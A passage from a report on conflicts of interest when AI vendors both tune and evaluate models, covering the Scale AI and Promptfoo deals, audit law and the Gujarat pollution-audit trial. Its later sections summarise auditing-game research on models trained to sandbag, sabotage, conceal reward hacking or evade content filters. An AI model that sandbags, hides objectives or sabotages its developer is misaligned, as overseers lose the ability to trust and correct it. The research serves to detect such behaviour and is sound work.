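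Perhaps the best argument for bundling evaluation with tuning is that the client usually wants the truth. A bank that deploys a bad assistant will have to deal with the complaints, so it has good reason to prefer an accurate report to a flattering one. But the manager who chose the vendor may want a good score to show the board, and the vendor may know this. The bank itself also benefits from a good score, whether or not it is accurate, once it wants to show the report to a regulator or a business customer.

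### Meta's stake in Scale AI

An evaluator's independence can change suddenly if another company buys a stake in it. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the stake carried no votes and that only a few of Scale AI's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow Wang.

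Scale AI also worked for Meta's competitors, some of which feared that Meta would learn what they were building. The prompts in preference data can show which weaknesses a developer is trying to fix. Google planned to leave Scale, according to a Reuters report that Metz cites, and Verdict reported that Microsoft and xAI were considering doing the same.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of alarm. Its finance chief said just after the deal that OpenAI would keep working with Scale AI. Days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work, but said the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment because OpenAI needed more specialised expertise. Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

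Scale AI responded in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), promising that Meta would get no access to Scale AI's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang would remain on Scale AI's board but stay out of daily operations, and directors would withdraw from matters where they had a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said that Meta had "no preferential access" (Bloomberg Tax, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

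These promises address confidentiality, the customers' main complaint, but not whether Scale AI can fairly rank Meta's models against those of Meta's rivals. Lennon and Levinson don't mention the SEAL leaderboards, although a Meta executive would now sit on the board of the company that runs them. Meta's Muse models may lead the finance ranking because they are good at finance, but readers can't check this without the private questions and the grading records.

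Losing other customers could make Scale AI more dependent on Meta. If Meta provided 10% of a vendor's revenue and customers who provided another 50% left, Meta's share would rise to 20% even if its spending stayed the same. Meta's lack of voting rights limits its formal control of Scale AI but doesn't reduce this dependence.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo was a small company with a widely used open-source tool for testing and red teaming AI systems. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI "coworkers". Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* says that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by then. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that the users included teams at Anthropic and Google, two of OpenAI's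 main competitors. It argues that they adopted the tool on the understanding that no single vendor owned it.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open source and to support many providers' models. D'Angelo said the project would keep accepting outside contributions, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI pledged to keep the existing licence.

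Eight months later, the promises about the licence and maintenance appeared to be holding. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found the code still under the permissive MIT licence on 9 November, with a new release on 25 October and changes that same day. Promptfoo's project page still offered comparisons of OpenAI's models with Claude, Gemini and Llama after the purchase.

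The open licence protects clients because they can read the tests, change them, run them on their own machines, and keep using an old copy if they dislike OpenAI's next version. Scale AI's customers lacked this protection because they had to send their data to the vendor and couldn't inspect its private benchmarks.

But few clients read the code, and OpenAI's staff now decide which attacks to add first and set the defaults. Each attack could be fair and the set could still miss a weakness common in OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that this has happened. The conflict is most direct for OpenAI's own tuning customers, because OpenAI sends users of the evaluation service it is closing to Promptfoo. A bank among those customers could also run a second tool and choose its own model to judge the results.

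Other red-teaming companies have also found buyers. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler's purchase of SPLX, Anaconda's of Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Dreadnode, which hadn't closed by early November. These buyers don't compete with OpenAI or Google to sell leading language models, so their conflicts of interest are different, but their testers could still recommend the buyers' other products. A client can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to report any change of ownership and lets the client leave if ownership changes.

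### Auditors and credit-rating agencies

US law already bars accounting firms from auditing certain kinds of their own work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which lists nine services that an accounting firm can't sell to a company it audits. The SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003) explains how the US stock-market regulator applied the list. A firm may not audit bookkeeping it did itself. For several other services, the ban applies unless the firm can reasonably conclude that it won't have to audit the results.

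That second test applies well to AI. It would bar a vendor that tuned the bank's customer assistant from auditing that assistant, but might still let the vendor audit a fraud-detection model it had never worked on. The rules also let an auditor recommend improvements to a client's financial controls, but not take over the client's internal audit work on them. By analogy, an evaluator could tell the bank how its assistant fails and suggest a remedy, but couldn't sell the bank the tuning data to fix it.

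Tuning vendors could easily copy some of the milder rules on auditor independence. A company must disclose what it pays its auditor for audits, tax work and other services. Audit partners can't earn bonuses for selling other services to their audit clients. A vendor could publish its tuning fee with its test results and pay its testers no commission on tuning sales.

The comparison with auditing doesn't justify condemning all bundled testing. Investors rely on audits because they can't inspect a company's books themselves, while the bank can inspect its own assistant and often orders tests only to improve it. Companies likewise check their own accounts all year without objection. Auditors also work to accounting standards that they didn't write for one client, whereas a tuning vendor may have written the rubric. The ban left audited companies paying their auditors, so even completely separating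 tuning from testing wouldn't make testers fully independent financially.

Auditors also have a financial interest in more auditing. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the SEC plans to ease some post-Enron rules and that accounting firms are trying to protect the fees they would lose. A firm that sells only AI tests could likewise be expected to favour more testing.

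Credit rating agencies are a closer match for an outside firm that a developer pays. Under the "issuer-pay" model, a company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate them, while under the "subscriber-pay" model, investors pay for the ratings. An issuer-paid agency may fear losing its customer if it gives a harsh rating. Jim Hamilton's blog (2011) describes an SEC staff report that raised concerns at every agency examined, including apparent failures to follow rating methods and manage conflicts of interest. The SEC (2025) still examines the agencies and reports on their conflicts every year.

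A bank that buys a test for its own use resembles a subscriber, since it pays for the information and is harmed if the information is wrong. If the bank then shows the report to its regulator, it becomes more like an issuer, because it has paid for a document that someone else will rely on. The same report can therefore be reasonable evidence for the bank but poor evidence for the regulator.

The comparison with rating agencies understates one problem with bundled evaluation, because a tuning vendor helped make the model it evaluates, while a rating agency doesn't issue the bonds it rates. Whether a bond defaults is also public, so investors can eventually compare ratings with results. Nobody keeps a similar record of how tuned models performed after a vendor approved them.

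Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for AI audits instead. Brundage and colleagues list these options but recommend none, because there is little evidence about which work beyond a few studies, such as a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They do think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

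### Which uses the argument defeats

The argument against bundling tuning with evaluation is right when someone outside the contract has to rely on the vendor's overall verdict. Regulators, insurers and companies considering buying the bank's assistant shouldn't accept the vendor's test of its own tuning as the only evidence that the assistant is safe. The vendor's score is also a poor basis for deciding whether the vendor has earned a performance payment or whether its model is better than a competitor's.

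The objection to vendors evaluating their own work is weaker when they are looking for faults. If the vendor reports a prompt that gets past the identity check, the bank can try it, and the result doesn't depend on who found it. A long list of faults may still exaggerate how common they are, especially if the vendor is selling the repairs. An empty list is weaker evidence, because the bank can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the vendor didn't look hard enough.

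A bundled test is also reasonable for choosing between two variants that the same vendor tuned. The vendor usually earns the same whichever one the bank picks, so it has little reason to favour either, although its raters may make the same mistakes about both. A vendor's report that its own tuning failed is more convincing if the vendor has to fix the model at its own expense.

The hardest case is a claim that tuning improved the model by a particular amount. The bank can use that figure for its own decisions if it chose the test requests, graders marked both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the bank's staff rechecked a sample. If the bank also plans to show the figure to a regulator, it should hire a separate evaluator before tuning begins, while it can still set aside fresh requests and keep a copy of the starting model.

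## Which laws, standards and outside assessors check the evaluators

If the bank hires a separate evaluator, it still has to know whether that firm is competent and independent. Several laws and standards now apply to people who test AI, but most concern the largest model developers or particular uses, such as hiring. For a vendor that tunes and tests an ordinary customer assistant, the contract is usually the only check.

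| Check | Whom it covers | Independence it requires | Does it reach an ordinary company's tuned model? | Does it reach the vendor that tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The company responsible for the system | Usually none, because the company assesses itself | Only for uses such as credit scoring | Only through its contract |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models that sign it | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | No | No |
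| California's auditor registry, from 2029 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law | No auditing of one's own work | If state law requires controls on it | Yes |
| California's verification organisations | Bodies that apply for the status | Pay that doesn't depend on the result | If its owner volunteers | Only if it applies |
| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor | No | No |
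| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify AI management | No consulting on management systems | Its owner's procedures only | Its procedures, if it wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that seek accreditation | Controls on bias, though in-house laboratories qualify | If the accreditation covers the test | If it seeks accreditation |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Those two developers | Terms agreed with the developer | No | No |
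| Hiring, medical and banking rules | Employers, device makers and banks | Varies | For the uses they cover | Mostly by limiting what its report can prove |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system or has it developed, then sells or uses it under its own name. If a bank orders a tuned assistant and puts its own name on it, the bank is normally the provider of that system and the vendor is a supplier.

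Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. High-risk uses include judging a person's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. A notified body, an organisation authorised by a government, has to assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval. Notified bodies have to be independent of the provider and can't help develop high-risk systems or sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement.

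Those conditions would rule out a tuning vendor. But a bank that tunes a model to score loan applicants doesn't need a notified body, so it could base its own assessment largely on the vendor's tests. An assistant that answers questions about card payments isn't high-risk, and the bank's main duty is to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay their rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to repeat the assessment, and a new round of tuning could count as a substantial modification.

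Under the Act, a company that supplies services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. The Act's preamble lists model training, testing and evaluation among such services, so the rule covers the vendor indirectly. The agreement could help the bank obtain the raw test data, but the rule doesn't prevent the vendor from having a stake in the result.

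### When a company that tunes a model becomes its provider

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that companies tune. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission calls this threshold indicative.

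Preference tuning comes nowhere near it. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The threshold is therefore about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Suppose the bank's vendor tunes this model on 2,000 preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each, in three passes:

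$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (6 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{17}$$

DPO also has to run the starting model on each pair, but even counting that, the total is more than half a million times too small. The bank can still become the provider of a high-risk *system* with hardly any tuning, for example by using its support model to rank loan applicants.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which both outside evaluators and the developer's own staff test each model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The code also requires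 that evaluators get adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes.

In practice, evaluators often lack all of these, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. A developer and its evaluator could therefore disagree about whether, say, a week with a chat window was enough. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, so it may yet have to decide what counts as appropriate.

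### California's two audit laws

California has come closest to a direct rule against bundled evaluation. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 on auditors and SB 813 on verification organisations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public registry. The law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars registered auditors from any audit that requires them to evaluate their own work, including anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. It also bars financial or business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, but a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.

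Under this rule, a vendor that tuned the bank's model clearly couldn't audit it. One that supplied only the preference pairs might argue that it hadn't "materially" developed anything. That argument looks weak because the pairs determine what the model learns from tuning, but nobody can be sure until the state or a court decides a case.

The larger limit is that the ban applies only to covered audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A side-by-side comparison to help the bank choose between two versions of its assistant isn't a covered audit, so the vendor can go on testing its own work. The ban would apply if the bank bought a regulatory audit, which vendors such as Appen offer, to show that it meets a Californian rule on automated decisions.

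AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, and it can lose its registration if it breaks the rules. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired afterward.

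SB 813 creates a voluntary status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which lets these organisations charge market rates but not accept payment that depends on the result. They must be free of the assessed company's control and report changes in their funding every year. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, but unlike AB 1405, the law does not explicitly ban auditors from assessing their own work.

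Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed late amendments that made this explicit and removed both a proposed state commission and state-set safety standards. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the scheme as voluntary. An audit may help a company that is sued over harm from its model, because the court can consider the audit, though it doesn't decide the case.

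### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois went further than California in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits, but only of major frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A newer Californian proposal would place independent auditors inside such companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters story that also ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's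 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Deadlines for minimum control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the December deadline. Companies also have less than four weeks to find an auditor, so they will be tempted to choose a firm that already knows their models, which could well be one that already sells them data or testing. The accord will do little for auditor independence unless the January standards exclude such firms.

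Scale AI has proposed that the government name the risks it cares about and that third-party evaluators build and run the tests. The company says this would let risks be "impartially evaluated". If the government assigned the work, developers could not choose a lenient tester. But if the government hired Scale AI, the company would still have a conflict of interest from its training-data business.

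### What a certificate covers

A vendor may instead offer the bank a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and records for its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on an older standard that bars certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems, so the certifier has to be separate from the vendor.

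The certifier examines how the vendor is run, not whether its results are right. A vendor could always follow its written procedure for choosing graders, earn the certificate and still report a failure rate three times the true rate.

Laboratory accreditation comes closer to what the bank needs. Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body checks whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The laboratory has to validate its methods, estimate its measurement uncertainty and manage risks to its impartiality. An accredited vendor would have to justify its margins of error to an outside expert, which would be an improvement on many sales reports. But the standard doesn't require the laboratory to be a separate company. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify, so a tuning vendor's could too.

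No tuning vendor appears to hold laboratory accreditation for evaluating language models. One difficulty is that accreditation suits a stable method that a second laboratory can repeat, while red teamers change their attacks as models change. A fixed benchmark with a documented grader would be easier to accredit. Many technology suppliers do hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which are a good reason to trust a vendor with the bank's chat logs, but these cover information security and not the accuracy of the vendor's win rates.

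Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers and specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the PCAOB, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US public companies. They also recommend funding public research into the quality of AI audits, which would be useful well beyond the frontier developers.

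### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest outside scrutiny of AI developers now comes from independent evaluators working inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

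Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Both have daily access, but a bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay matters more for a model than for most products, because a report published after OpenAI has replaced the model can't help anyone decide whether to use it.

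Some of these names recur because there are few assessors. METR works inside both companies, and Apollo Research also ran the experiment on reward-seeking jointly with OpenAI. Joint research ties an assessor to a developer much less closely than tuning the developer's model would, but strict auditing rules would at least require the assessor to disclose it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), written for a group of leading developers, also acknowledges the shortage of qualified assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, so they can easily come to depend on the companies they test.

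AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. MINT Research says it took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind. Such audits can use a secure computing set-up that lets the auditor examine sensitive material without taking a copy away, which Carly Tryens of AVERI describes as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". A bank with confidential customer records could use a similar arrangement with an outside tester, although the cost might be hard to justify for a single assistant.

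None of these assessors examines a client's tuned model. If the bank tunes an OpenAI model, a good report from METR or Transluce is evidence about the starting model, and the tuning may undo some of what the assessors checked.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has verified and how much it has accepted on the company's word.

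| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, takes fewer statements on trust and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
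| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels cover whole companies as well as models, because a developer can cause harm through poor security or with a model it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a conclusion expire when its assumptions stop being true, which could happen when the model is updated.

The scheme was designed for frontier developers, but it also helps describe the bank's position. An outside firm that tests the assistant through a chat window relies on the vendor to say which version it is testing, and cannot tell if the vendor substitutes a safer one. A firm that can inspect the files and deployment records doesn't have to take the vendor's word. The bank can usually give its evaluator that access to its own systems without waiting for new technology, unless the model runs on the developer's servers.

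More access doesn't automatically produce better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discusses how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. An assessor could read every internal message about a model and still have no reliable test of whether it would deceive its users.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a definite claim to verify, and that companies make few standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their AI. There is no settled way to measure that risk, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to pass it in training. Cotra therefore calls talk of auditing "putting the cart before the horse" and says companies should make their evidence about risk transparent.

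Brundage and colleagues agree that today's audits are limited but doubt that publication alone would solve the problem, since many relevant details are legitimately secret and require expertise to interpret. The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer could publish its test methods and results while an auditor checked the secret parts.

Cotra's objection is weaker for a bank. The claim "The tuned model answers no more of these 440 harmful requests than the starting model did" is precise, and another firm could check it in a few days. An auditor can tell whether a payment assistant got worse, even if they can't yet tell whether a frontier model might escape human control.

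### Whether companies act on outside findings

Independent evaluations also need to lead to changes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out whether they do. Casper, Singh and their co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

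For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% covers every problem that drew no public response explicitly crediting the finding, so it includes any that developers fixed quietly. Evaluators may also have reported some faults privately and seen them fixed without publishing anything. The true rate of inaction is probably lower, but outsiders can't tell by how much, which is a serious failing in a system meant to let them rely on the results.

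The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the leading companies have published fuller versions of their safety frameworks, the documents that state what they will do about dangerous results. However, these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

A contract can do more than the current public arrangements to get faults fixed. A bank buying a tuned model can refuse to accept it, and withhold payment, until the vendor has fixed the faults an evaluator found and the evaluator has retested it. Evaluators who publish a public report have no payment to withhold. The Belfer researchers recommend formal duties to respond, repair and follow up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

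### Hiring, medicine and banking

Legal rules for non-frontier models tend to depend on what the model is used for. Some of these rules apply to models that no AI safety law would cover.

A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have each tool audited for bias within the year before they use it and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. A vendor that tuned a model to score job applicants therefore couldn't do this audit, however small the model was.

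The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so employers can argue that theirs don't. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The digital rights advocacy group warns that badly designed assessment schemes can miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, an audit that measured only hiring rates by sex and race would not show whether a tool rejected applicants with disabilities.

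Medical rules cover tuned models more thoroughly. In the EU, most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients needs approval from a notified body, which can't have designed the product or advised its maker on it. A company that tunes a language model to diagnose skin conditions therefore faces an outside check regardless of what its vendor reports.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on reviewing the maker's own evidence. A maker can submit a plan that sets out in advance which changes it will make to an AI device, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If a retrained version stays within the plan and passes, the maker can release it without a new application. The maker or its vendor can still run the tests. The safeguards are the FDA's approval of the method before the results are known and a principle it published with its Canadian and British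 counterparts in 2021, that test data should be independent of training data. A vendor that wrote both sets of data from one specification would have trouble meeting that principle.

In 2011, US regulators issued guidance that called for banks' models to be validated by people who hadn't built them and had no stake in whether they passed. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks have to validate models independently and hold a supplier's model to the same standard as their own. The validators can be bank staff if they are separate from the developers. If such a bank treats its customer assistant as a model under these rules, a report from the vendor that tuned it can be part of the evidence but can't be the independent validation.

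EU banks have a legal right in some cases to inspect a supplier rather than rely on its report. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, contracts for technology services that support a critical or important function must let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier. This probably covers a tuning platform that keeps a payment system running, but probably not a vendor whose raters rank the tone of support replies. With a vendor that isn't covered, the bank has only the inspection rights it negotiated.

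## How to test a vendor's evaluation

Inspection rights help a bank only if it knows what to check. A vendor's evaluation can mislead because someone deliberately distorts the results or because honest testers miss faults. The best experimental evidence on deliberate distortion comes from pollution auditors in India. To measure how much testers miss, researchers plant known faults in models and count how many the testers find.

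### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant has chosen and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

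- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, engineers made surprise visits to some of these plants too. The auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limits, but the engineers found only 55.7% within them. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Plants were paying less for an audit than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

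The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affected the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

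Because the trial made all four changes at once, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They estimated the gross cost of the scheme at about $1,300 per plant.

### What a bank can copy

The trial is strong evidence that the same auditors will report differently depending on who pays them and who checks their work. But it compared two ways of hiring outside auditors, and a vendor that tests its own tuning has a greater conflict of interest than an auditor hired either way.

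Rechecking also works well for AI evaluations because a second grader can judge exactly the same stored answers as the first, whereas a plant's emissions can change between two visits. The bank could also copy the bonus by paying the evaluator more when its grades agree with a blind recheck, and never for a high score.

Randomly assigning evaluators and paying them from a central pool requires an authority over many clients and evaluators, and model tuning has no such authority. The bank can get part of the benefit by choosing the evaluator itself and fixing the fee in advance. It can also withhold payment from the vendor, though it lacks the power Gujarat's regulator had to disconnect a plant's electricity.

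The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors had a list of pollutants and a standard way to measure each one, while red teamers have to work out what to look for. The trial shows how to make auditors report what they find, but not whether an honest tester would find a hidden fault in a model.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

In a planted-defect test, somebody trains copies of a model to have known faults, mixes them with clean copies, and gives them all to an evaluator without saying which is which. Researchers call these exercises auditing games. In a 2025 game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. But the game included no clean models, so teams faced no penalty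 for assuming that a model was faulty.

Including clean models makes the exercise much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute with five models. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. The other three were clean but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having flagged all three clean models and missed one sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

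One game with five models can't establish a general success rate. The team that built these models was also trying to fool the auditors, and a vendor's accidental mistakes would be less well disguised. Still, the game shows that an evaluator can produce a long list of suspicions that are mostly wrong.

Anthropic did better when it tested its own audit process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditor caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two clean ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so this was a fairly easy test. A tuning vendor could usefully run a similar test before asking clients to trust its evaluations.

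### How much access helps

Auditing games with human auditors are slow and expensive, so recent benchmarks use AI auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each attempt.

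With ordinary chat alone, the investigator's list included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity needed access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but did less well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have.

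These figures make the investigator look more reliable than it is in one respect, because the benchmark had no clean models and didn't penalise wrong guesses. A bank that received ten suspicions would still have to find out which, if any, were real.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran a test closer to a client's problem. They tuned OpenAI models in 13 ways, eight of them designed to make the model harmful without triggering a content filter. An AI auditor then scored the risk of each tuned model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of harmful models flagged the model when the researchers set the score threshold so that about 1% of audits of clean models did so.

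| What the auditor could use | Audits that detected the harmful model |
|---|---|
| Questions to the starting and tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data, and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests it could adapt to the data | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

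Questioning the models was nearly useless by itself, because several of the faults appeared only in response to particular kinds of prompt. The auditor learned which prompts to try from the training data. An outside firm that tests the bank's assistant through a chat window is at a serious disadvantage because it lacks this data, which the tuning vendor already has. The bank can fix this by making the vendor hand over its preference pairs.

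The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks because the researchers ran only 100 audits of clean models with each set of tools, all on the same five models. A single false alarm therefore changes the rate by one percentage point. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some alarms on supposedly clean models were also justified. A model tuned on the everyday instructions in Alpaca gave the auditor a harmful answer to a request that the starting model had refused.

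Combining several audits improved detection. When an AI auditor could see the training data and question both models, a single audit detected 5.6% of harmful models with no false alarms. The rate rose to 49.4% when another AI auditor reviewed ten such audits before giving a score.

### Planted faults and natural ones

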